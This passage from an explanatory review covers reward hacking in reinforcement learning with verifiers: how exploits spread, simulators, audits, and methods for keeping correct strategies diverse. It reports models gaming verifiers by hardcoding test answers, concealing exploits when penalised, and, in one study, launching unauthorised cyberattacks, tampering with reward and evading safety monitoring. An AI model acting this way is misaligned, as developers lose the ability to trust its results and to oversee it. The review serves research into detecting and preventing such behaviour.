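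The result in the hard version agrees with the LeetCode results, since an exploit spreads faster when honest work earns little. The result in the easy version depends on Prime Intellect having added the secret reward to the open one, so that a text that met every condition could still score higher by including the word. In the LeetCode runs, a correct program already earned full reward, so an exploit could not increase it.

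A rule that forbids the exploit can also make it more common. Prime Intellect told the model to avoid the letter "v", which rules out the secret word "silver", and the model used the exploit more often. Many ordinary words also contain a "v", so the rule made the open reward harder to earn.

### Simulating the competition

Running every recipe to see when exploits take over would take a lot of compute, so Deng and colleagues built SimHack, a simulator that predicts the onset from a few smaller runs. For each problem, it tracks only the probabilities that the model writes a correct program, an exploit or anything else, and it leaves out the model's weights.

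At each step, the simulator draws rollouts from these probabilities, calculates group-relative advantages as GRPO does, and changes the logits for the next step. If Δ is the amount by which training has moved the logit of one behaviour on one problem, then, leaving out a term that smooths successive updates,

$$\Delta_{t+1}=(1+\eta A_t)\,\Delta_t+\eta\,b_t$$

where η follows the learning rate. A_t strengthens or weakens a tendency that training has already changed, and b_t adds a new change. Both depend on what the simulator drew for every problem in the batch, so a rewarded exploit on one problem can make exploits more likely on others.

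The bandit model of competing strategies had no such spread between prompts, and its coefficients came from theory, whereas SimHack learns them from recorded runs. With 992 problems and two behaviours that can influence others, there are nearly four million possible pairwise effects. The simulator therefore gives each combination of problem and behaviour two short lists of numbers, one for its influence on others and one for their influence on it, and calculates each effect from these lists.

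Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the onset for eight recipes with the 4-billion-parameter model. For each recipe, they also made a prediction from five real runs and tested both predictions against five other real runs.

| Prediction from | Average error in the median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
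| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |

The large error of the real runs shows how much chance affects the onset. One recipe, which used a lower learning rate, also makes the results look slightly better than they are. Both methods predicted its onset with no error, probably because its runs never reached the threshold and so their onset was set to the last step. Without this recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%.

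The compute savings are less certain than the accuracy. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for one run of the larger model. This comparison leaves out measuring the larger model's starting probabilities, for which Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems. Those million or so rollouts are roughly as many as 20 average runs of the larger model generate at 256 per step. Using this much compute makes sense for a developer who wants to compare many recipes, because the same measurements can be used for all of them.

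The researchers used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the problems, then trained real models with them. Exploits took over 96.6% later on average than with four comparison orderings. Before that point, accuracy, counting only correct programs without an exploit, was 4.7% higher in relative terms. The comparison group included the easy-first order and one that put the most exploitable problems first, so the gain over an ordinary random order may be smaller. The delay gives a developer more time to train and stop, but it doesn't remove the loophole.

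The simulator can also rank problems by how strongly an exploit on one spreads to the rest. In the runs with printed examples, the programs it ranked highest took shortcuts or hardcoded answers. Wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were more common at first, but clear cases of hardcoding came to dominate.

All this requires someone to label the exploits in the reference runs. Deng and colleagues could do so because they had the full tests, but a developer who doesn't know about a loophole in their verifier has no such labels.

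### When wrong answers displace correct ones

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study that situation mathematically. They use Joar Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, in which one policy earns more of the measured reward than another but less of the reward the designer intended. Here the measured reward is the share of answers the verifier accepts, and the intended reward is the share that are correct.

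Let p_G be the probability of a correct answer and p_H the probability of an accepted error, which they call a hack. The verifier accepts a share p = p_G + p_H of all answers, and the hacked share of those is q = p_H/p. Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer and that training follows the average gradient exactly. The log of the ratio p_H/p_G, written z, then changes at the rate

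$$\dot z=p(1-p)\left[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\right]$$

where s_G, s_H and s_N are the directions of weight change that most increase the log probability of correct, hacked and rejected answers. The hacked share grows whenever the expression in brackets is positive.

The last term, the hack bias, can't be negative. It increases with q because hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to how often the model writes them. The other term, the correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers, and negative if it favours correct answers over hacks.

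If each kind of answer has its own logit, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q. The hacked share then grows only if it is already above one half. This is the earlier bandit result that the more common of two equally rewarded options gains share. The table shows what the formulas give for three starting points.

| Correct | Hacked | Rejected | Hacked share of accepted answers | Change in that share | Change in correct answers |
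|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 60% | 25% | falls | rise |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 67% | grows | rise |
| 10% | 60% | 30% | 86% | grows | fall |

The average reward rises in all three rows. In the middle row, hacks make up a growing share of the accepted answers, but the model still gets better at the task. Only the last row is reward hacking by Skalse's definition, because correctness falls there while the reward rises.

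This simple case doesn't fit the LeetCode runs, where an exploit could start out rare and still take over, because it gives correct answers a logit of their own. A model can choose to make an honest attempt, but it can't choose whether the attempt succeeds. If training changes only the choice between honest attempts and exploits, it raises or lowers correct and rejected answers together, so s_G equals s_N and the leakage is zero. The hack bias is still positive, and the hacked share grows from any starting level. If training also makes honest attempts more successful, the leakage is negative, and learning the task slows or reverses that growth.

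Moya and colleagues tested their equation on a bandit problem with shared features, always starting with two-thirds of answers accepted. With an initial hacked share of 10%, correctness rose throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. Changing only the features of the rejected answers could also affect whether correctness fell, so the starting share alone doesn't determine the outcome in this theory either.

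Verifiers also accept wrong answers in tasks other than coding. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* studied puzzles in which a model has to infer a rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", from labelled examples. Models trained with RLVR listed the label of each example instead of stating a rule, and the verifier accepted the list because it checked only the labels.

### Why the training record is not enough

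Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee finding the hacks in a training run from the verifier's feedback alone, even with a complete record of every prompt, answer, reward and weight update.

Suppose the verifier accepts two kinds of answer, A and B, but only one kind is correct. Whichever it is, the verifier gives both a reward of 1, so the model samples the same answers and receives the same rewards and updates. A monitor that uses only this record must reach the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

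The argument also applies to attempts to reduce hacks. An update that makes B less likely removes errors in one case and correct answers in the other, so no rule based on the record is guaranteed in both cases to reduce hacks without losing correct answers.

The proof is strong because it allows almost any division of the accepted answers into right and wrong, including absurd ones. But the record contains the text of every program, and a programmer who understands the problem can often see that a program only repeats the examples. Moya and colleagues accept that such knowledge can rule out many of the possible cases. A monitor can therefore work in practice, but it needs information about the task that the reward doesn't contain.

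A KL penalty brings in nothing of this kind. It can still limit how far the hack probability moves from that of the reference model. For rewards of 0 and 1 and a policy that starts at the reference, they derive

$$|p_H-p_{H,\text{ref}}|\leq\sqrt{\frac{1-p_0}{2\beta}}$$

where p₀ is the initial acceptance rate. With p₀ = 0.2 and β = 0.001, the usual setting in the LeetCode runs, the limit is 20. Since a probability can't change by more than 1, the guarantee is empty. Keeping the change below 0.1 would take a β of 40, which would hardly let the model learn at all. A small penalty may slow an exploit in practice, but this bound gives no assurance that it will.

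### What audits add

An audit checks whether an accepted answer is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate h, the direction of weight change that most increases the probability of hacks, and then move the weights in the opposite direction. If they audit each accepted answer with a probability of 25%, they count each hack they find four times, so the estimate is right on average.

Moving against h can also make correct answers less likely, because both kinds depend on the same weights. They therefore remove the part of h that lies along the reward gradient g:

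$$u=-\lambda\left(h-\frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

λ sets the strength of the correction u. Since u is at right angles to g, it has no immediate effect on the acceptance rate, so any probability it takes from hacks must go to correct answers. Hacks become less common if the correction is stronger than the push towards them from the verifier's reward.

They tried this on Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace six digits according to a rule to produce a 12-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so copying it was a hack that passed the verifier. The model first learned from examples of correct, hacked and rejected answers, then went through 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 answers each.

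| Training | Correct | Accepted but wrong | Accepted in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| GRPO | 2.2% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| With correction, all accepted answers audited | 97.2% | 1.7% | 98.9% |
| With correction, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% | 99.5% |
| Without removing the part along g, all audited | 98.4% | 1.2% | 99.7% |
| Without removing the part along g, a quarter audited | 96.1% | 3.4% | 99.5% |

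Under plain GRPO, a developer who watched only the reward would have seen an almost perfect run. When a quarter of the accepted answers were audited, the model became correct after an average of 72 audits. Removing the part along the reward gradient made 85.0% of answers correct after five rounds, compared with 65.6% for the simpler correction, but by the end the simpler correction did at least as well.

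The predicted direction of change held in every run, even though the experiment, unlike the exact theory, used sampled gradients, finite steps and the AdamW optimizer. The experiment is a much weaker test of whether a few audits can stop a rare exploit. Hacks made up 56% of the accepted answers at the start, so more than half of the first audits would find one. If hacks made up 0.1%, 72 audits would have only a 7% chance of finding any. The exploit could already be spreading by the time audits found enough hacks to estimate a direction.

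The theorem also assumes that the audits cover every hack the model might write and that their labels are always correct. Audits can work without full coverage, because suppressing some hacks can suppress similar ones, but an exploit that no audit recognises may be unaffected. The simpler correction is equivalent to subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each hack, and Deng and colleagues warn that penalising detected exploits can teach a model to conceal them.

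### When exploits spread to other conduct

Reinforcement learning can amplify exploits that a model picked up during earlier fine-tuning, as Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Countdown-Code*. Whether a model uses exploits it hasn't practised seems to depend on its family. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI fine-tuned models on some kinds of exploit and tested them on others. GPT-OSS models used the new kinds more often whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

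More seriously, a model rewarded for exploits may start to behave badly in unrelated situations. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in November 2025, after training models on the company's own coding tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. They told the models about the loopholes either in the prompt or through about 70,000 invented documents in earlier training.

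When the prompt described the loopholes, all four models learned to use them in most runs. The wider misconduct was much less consistent. In the runs that used only documents, two Olmo models learned the exploits and two GPT-OSS models didn't. The highest overall misconduct score among the Olmo models was 12.8%, which matches an average over six tests. Most of that score came from one test, Frame Colleague, where the rate was 65%. The other five averaged 2.4%. The documents may also have caused some of the misconduct, since two of the four models scored worse after reading them, before any reinforcement learning.

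OpenAI had also found mixed results in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Two models that had learned to exploit coding tests scored 0% on its main measure of misalignment but showed some other misaligned behaviour in further tests.

The strongest evidence since then that learned exploits spread to other misconduct comes from Anthropic's *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, published in August 2026. Researchers trained a model the size of the company's Opus models on 80 production environments they knew were exploitable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. Its misconduct therefore seems to have been aimed at reward on the current task, as its exploits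 in training were.

These models differ in size, training tasks and prior training, so the studies can't show which of these factors determines how far exploits spread. But the studies give developers a reason to repair loopholes even where the exploit is harmless. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misconduct, and that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

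## Rewards that keep several correct strategies alive

Audits and better tests can help ensure that only correct answers earn reward, but they don't affect how a policy divides its probability among those answers. The usual reward doesn't depend on that division, and the strategy that starts with the most probability tends to take over. A developer who wants rarer correct strategies to survive has to change either what training maximises or what the model samples.

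### Rewarding a set of answers

One option is to score answers in sets of k. A set gets a reward of 1 if any of its answers is correct and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is pass@k. A second correct answer in the same set adds nothing, so the policy loses less reward by trying something unusual.

If the policy solves a problem with probability p on each try, the new objective is 1 − (1 − p)^k. By the chain rule, its gradient is

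$$\nabla_\theta\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]=k\,(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,p$$

For each problem, the gradient of the ordinary objective is ∇p, where p is the chance that an answer is correct. Scoring answers in sets of k multiplies that problem's update by k(1 − p)^(k−1). The factor (1 − p)^(k−1) is the chance that the other k − 1 answers all fail, which is the only case where one more correct answer changes the set's reward.

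| Success rate p | Weight for k = 8 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.5 |
| 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 0.25 | 1.1 |
| 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 0.0000008 |

Training concentrates on hard problems, because a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time gets nearly four times its ordinary weight, while one it solves 90% of the time gets almost none.

This doesn't by itself equalise correct strategies, because the weight depends only on the total success rate and is the same for all of them. In the bandit model, the difference between two correct strategies' logits now changes on average by

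$$k\,(1-p)^{k-1}\,(1-p)\,(p_1-p_2)$$

so the more common strategy still pulls ahead, only at a different speed. If two correct strategies have probabilities of 40% and 20%, the weight at k = 8 is 0.013. The policy would hardly move from that 2:1 ratio, but it would also go on getting 40% of its answers wrong.

### Pass@k training

*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) builds this objective into GRPO. In the simplest version, every answer receives the advantage of its set, so a wrong answer benefits if it happens to share a set with a correct one. The final version removes this luck by averaging over every possible set of k answers from the group. The table compares the final version with GRPO for eight rollouts and sets of four.

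| Correct rollouts | GRPO, correct / wrong | Sets of four, correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +1.00 / −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.52 / −0.17 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.12 / −0.12 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | 0 / 0 |

Once five of the eight answers are correct, every set of four contains a correct one, and the problem no longer affects training. Chen and colleagues report that the total size of the updates peaks at 25% accuracy, compared with 50% for ordinary training. With their 32 rollouts per prompt, the formula puts the peak at 25% for sets of four and about 14% for sets of eight.

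They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on Enigmata, a collection of puzzles.

| Training | pass@1, 7B | pass@k, 7B | pass@1, 32B | pass@k, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 10.1% | 10.9% | 21.6% |
| Ordinary | 12.9% | 21.3% | 45.2% | 56.0% |
| Pass@k | 17.9% | 29.8% | 44.5% | 57.4% |
| Pass@k, then ordinary | 30.8% | 40.6% | 46.8% | 57.9% |

Much of the large gain at 7 billion parameters came from one category, code-breaking puzzles, where accuracy was 1.2% after ordinary training and 96.9% after both stages. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 95.8% with ordinary training alone, so the pass@k stage seems to have helped the smaller model overcome a difficulty that the larger one didn't have. The second stage may also have helped simply by adding training.

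Wrong answers can be rewarded as part of a set, so Chen and colleagues also tested whether rewarding mistakes was itself useful. They flipped the reward for 10% to 50% of wrong answers, and both pass@1 and pass@k got worse.

They conclude that pass@k training doesn't harm single-try accuracy. Lochab and colleagues got a different result when they used it to train three models on mathematics problems. Average pass@64 rose by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points over GRPO, but pass@1 fell by 4.7 to 6.7 points. Such a loss would be expected from how pass@k training weights problems, since it largely ignores those that the model solves most of the time but not always.

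Later variants try to avoid that drawback. SimKO adjusts the gradient at selected tokens, and F-GRPO scales down the updates from easy prompts and does not score answers in sets. In the same comparison, F-GRPO raised pass@64 by 1.5 to 3.2 points and lowered pass@1 by 0.7 to 2.7 points.

### Entropy bonuses reward varied mistakes

A more direct way to pay for variety is to add a bonus for entropy to the reward. The trouble is that a policy can also earn this bonus by being wrong in many different ways. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, work out how often the best policy under such a bonus would be wrong. If a problem has S possible correct answers and N possible wrong ones, and β is the strength of the bonus, then

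$$P(\text{wrong})=\frac{N}{N+S\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

With a million wrong answers for every correct one, the best policy is wrong 98% of the time at β = 0.1 but only 0.2% of the time at β = 0.05. The right β therefore depends on the ratio of wrong to correct answers, which nobody knows and which differs between problems.

Lochab and colleagues point out a further problem that arises when all the answers in a group are correct. Their advantages are then zero, so only the bonus affects the update, and it pushes probability towards wrong answers as well. They tried four strengths of the bonus on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and average pass@64 ranged from 1.5 points below GRPO to 0.2 points above it.

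In *Reasoning with Exploration*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that entropy tends to be high where a model checks or corrects itself and in behaviours that are rare in the base model, as well as at forking tokens. Their method adds a term based on entropy to each token's advantage. For tokens written where the model was uncertain, this strengthens the reward in correct answers and softens the penalty in wrong ones.

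A plain entropy bonus rewards the model for being uncertain, while the entropy-based advantage reinforces what the model wrote where it was uncertain, to encourage longer and deeper reasoning. However, it penalizes some mistakes less than GRPO does, so the benefit isn't limited to correct answers.

### An even split among correct answers

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), the method that Lochab and colleagues propose, does confine it. Let Z be the probability of a correct answer, q the way the policy divides that probability among the correct answers, and u an even division. The objective is

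$$L=\log Z-\tau\,D_{\text{KL}}(u\,\|\,q)$$

where τ sets how much an uneven division costs. Only one policy maximises it, the one that is always correct and gives every correct answer the same probability.

In practice, UCPO takes the total advantage that GRPO would give to the n correct rollouts in a group and shares it out differently. Rollout i receives n·w_i times its usual advantage, with

$$w_i=\frac{1-\tau}{n}+\tau\,\frac{1/\pi(y_i)}{\sum_j 1/\pi(y_j)}$$

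so less likely answers get more. Suppose five rollouts are correct. Four of them give the same answer, which the policy is four times as likely to write as the fifth. GRPO gives the two answers 4 units and 1 unit of advantage in total. UCPO gives them 3.7 and 1.3 at τ = 0.2, the setting in the main experiments, and 2.5 each at τ = 1.

At τ = 0.2, the common answer still gets more in total. In the bandit model, its lead would keep growing at 80% of the previous rate. The exact objective would start to shrink that lead once the success rate passed 1 − τ, but GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, which removes this effect. UCPO as implemented should therefore slow the narrowing rather than reverse it.

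Spreading probability evenly over correct answers can still favour one strategy. If a solution by factoring can be worded in 90 ways and one by the quadratic formula in 10, an even split over answers favours factoring by 9 to 1. The probability of a whole answer also shrinks with every token, so extra weight for unlikely answers may go to one that is merely long or oddly phrased.

The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks for two Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers and for Qwen2.5-7B. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@64.

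| Method | R1-distilled 1.5B | R1-distilled 7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.8% / 74.8% | 47.4% / 79.7% | 34.1% / 68.4% |
| Plain entropy bonus | 41.6% / 75.0% | 48.0% / 81.7% | 31.4% / 69.0% |
| Entropy-based advantage | 40.1% / 75.5% | 46.4% / 83.1% | 32.1% / 72.4% |
| Pass@k training | 35.1% / 77.9% | 42.7% / 79.9% | 28.8% / 71.1% |
| F-GRPO | 39.1% / 77.4% | 46.7% / 81.2% | 31.8% / 71.6% |
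| UCPO | 39.7% / 78.3% | 47.6% / 83.3% | 33.9% / 73.2% |

UCPO had the best pass@64 on all three models and lost at most two points of pass@1. Lochab and colleagues highlight its gain over GRPO on AIME 2024 with the distilled 7B model, from 70% to 80%, which is three more problems out of 30. The entropy-based advantage also reached 80% in that comparison. UCPO's gain on the same test was larger with Qwen2.5-7B, from 43.3% to 56.7%, but the entropy-based advantage reached 60%.

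Lochab and colleagues measured variety more directly, as the share of formulas in a correct answer that appear in no other correct answer to the same problem. On the AIME problems, this share rose from 0.150 under GRPO to 0.218 under UCPO, an increase of 45%. Averaged over four sets of problems, it rose by 18%, from 0.182 to 0.215. The plain entropy bonus lowered this average to 0.154, which fits the argument that such bonuses reward the wrong kind of variety. But a change of notation can make a formula count as new, so this measure doesn't count strategies either.

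A larger τ isn't always better. At τ = 0.5, pass@64 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell below GRPO's, possibly because the weights depended too heavily on a few very unlikely answers.

### Effective entropy

Fu and colleagues keep the entropy bonus but leave wrong answers out of it. Their effective entropy is

$$H_{\text{eff}}=-\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$$

and its gradient gives each correct answer a weight of −(1 + log π(y)) and each wrong answer a weight of zero. A correct answer with a log probability of −100 gets a weight of 99, and one with −200 gets 199. The weight would turn negative only for an answer with a probability above 1/e, or about 37%, which a long solution practically never has. Their training method, VEPO, multiplies this gradient by a small coefficient and adds it to GRPO's.

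Effective entropy isn't a pure measure of variety, because it also depends on how often the model is right:

$$H_{\text{eff}}=Z\,H(\text{answer}\mid\text{correct})-Z\log Z$$

VEPO's gain could therefore come just from reinforcing correct answers more strongly. To test this, Fu and colleagues replaced the varying weight with a constant one. Over six mathematics benchmarks, the constant weight raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 49.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 58.9% to 59.9% for a 7-billion-parameter one. VEPO reached 50.6% and 61.1%, so more than half of its gain came from favouring unlikely answers. Dividing by answer length made almost no difference at 7 billion parameters, which suggests the benefit doesn't depend on favouring long answers.

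The results for repeated sampling were mixed. Average pass@32 rose from 70.1% to 71.6% for the smaller model and from 77.2% to 78.5% for the larger one. But of the seven methods compared, VEPO had the best pass@32 on only three of the six benchmarks for the smaller model and one for the larger. On OlympiadBench, the smaller model did slightly worse with VEPO than with GRPO.

A direct count of strategies gives better evidence. The researchers took the 441 problems in MATH500 that both 7-billion-parameter models had solved at least eight times in 32 attempts. They drew eight correct answers per problem from each model, so that higher accuracy couldn't produce a higher count. They then grouped the answers by mathematical approach, using a procedure they had checked against human judgements. GRPO's answers used an average of 2.31 strategies per problem, and VEPO's used 2.68. The most common strategy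 for each problem accounted for an average of 68% of GRPO's answers and 61% of VEPO's.

### Preserving the existing mix

The objective in *LAD* (Li and Li, 2026) is meant to preserve the relative proportions of the correct strategies during training, rather than even them out. It trains the policy to match a target distribution in which each answer's previous probability is multiplied by exp(A/η), where A is the answer's advantage and η is a constant. Correct answers to the same prompt have the same advantage, so the target leaves the ratios between them unchanged.

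In a bandit problem with 50 options and three good regions, LAD kept all three regions while GRPO settled on a single option. Li and Li gave GRPO a KL penalty that made its optimal policy the same as LAD's, so the difference came from how training proceeded.

The tests also included programming, which most work in this area leaves out. Pass@16 rose only from 51.3% under GRPO to 52.0% on LiveCodeBench, and from 93.3% to 95.7% on HumanEval+. One limit of preserving proportions is that a strategy that starts at 1% of correct answers stays at about 1%.

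### Suggested strategies and a weaker model's openings

All of these objectives can only reweight answers that the model samples. New answers can come from starting rollouts with different first tokens, as in the work discussed earlier, or from guidance from outside the model.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, had GPT-4o mini suggest two techniques, such as the Pythagorean theorem, for each problem. During training, a rollout's prompt included one of them half the time and neither otherwise. An extra term in the objective taught the model to write the successful answers without the suggestion in its prompt.

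A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with suggestions and eight rollouts per problem averaged 48.9% on five mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO reached 45.4% with eight rollouts and needed 32 to reach 48.7%. The suggestions didn't have to be good, and picking them at random worked better than using the highest-ranked ones.

Even guidance from a much weaker model can help. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B continue partial solutions written by Gemma-2-2B on a fifth of its training prompts. Average pass@128 fell from 72.2% for the untrained model to 70.7% with this method, compared with 67.8% for GRPO.

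Another language model judged most of the openings useless or misleading. Openings by Qwen2.5-7B itself were of higher quality but raised pass@128 to only 68.8%. Shen and colleagues conclude that the openings help because their unfamiliarity forces the model off its usual path.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

Lochab et al. and Fu et al. started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. After plain GRPO, it solved 19% of AIME 2024 problems on a single try in Lochab et al.'s study and 33% in Fu et al.'s. One likely reason for the difference is that Lochab et al. allowed answers of up to 3,072 tokens and Fu et al. allowed up to 8,192, though the training problems also differed.

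A method's ranking can also change when baselines differ this much. The entropy-based advantage raised this model's average pass@64 by 0.7 points in the first study and lowered its average pass@32 by 2.0 points in the second. Small differences between methods in any one of these tables are therefore weak grounds for choosing among them. Fu and colleagues, however, repeated their comparison of VEPO and GRPO with three random seeds, and VEPO's average pass@32 was higher each time, by 1.2 to 1.6 points.

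Most of the models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and most of the problems were mathematical. In the one comparison at 32 billion parameters, pass@k training alone improved pass@k by 1.4 points, compared with 8.5 points at 7 billion. Such methods may be less necessary for larger models, or the puzzles may have suited the larger model better from the start.

Pass@k is also a poor substitute for counting strategies. It can rise because the model gets better at one method. It can also miss an increase in variety, because once a model solves a problem reliably, finding a second way to solve it can't raise the score. On MATH500, VEPO's 7-billion-parameter model used 16% more strategies per problem than GRPO's on the problems both often solved, but its pass@32 over the whole benchmark was 92.6%, compared with 92.4% for GRPO's.

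### When one reliable strategy is better

The value of variety depends on how people will use the model. Suppose method A always solves the same 70% of problems and never solves the rest. Method B solves 50% of all the problems, including half of the ones A can't solve.

| Use | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, always method A | 70% |
| One attempt, either method with equal chance | 60% |
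| Two attempts, both with method A | 70% |
| Two attempts, one with each method | 85% |

A user who reads only one answer is better off with a model that always uses A, unless the model can tell which problems B suits better. Variety helps when the model gets several attempts and there is a way to recognise a correct one, such as a test suite or a proof checker. The methods must also fail on different problems. If A failed at random on 10% of its attempts at every problem and B on 40%, two attempts with A would be more likely to produce a correct answer than one with each.

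Lochab and colleagues offer another argument for an even split. If conditions change after training and some correct strategies stop working, a policy that relies on one strategy may fail completely, while an even split over m strategies puts only 1/m of its probability on each one that fails. The even split protects against the worst case, but it lowers accuracy if the strategies weren't equally reliable to begin with. A verifier that checks only final answers can't prevent this loss, because it rewards a lucky success with a poor method as much as a success with a good one.

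An unreliable verifier is a stronger reason for caution. UCPO and effective entropy give extra weight to rare answers that the verifier accepts, including newly discovered exploits. When Fu and colleagues made the verifier accept 10% of wrong answers at random, average accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 50.6% to 48.8% with VEPO and from 48.4% to 46.8% with GRPO. VEPO kept its lead, but a model can't learn to exploit random errors. An exploit works every time, so a bonus for rare answers could help it spread.
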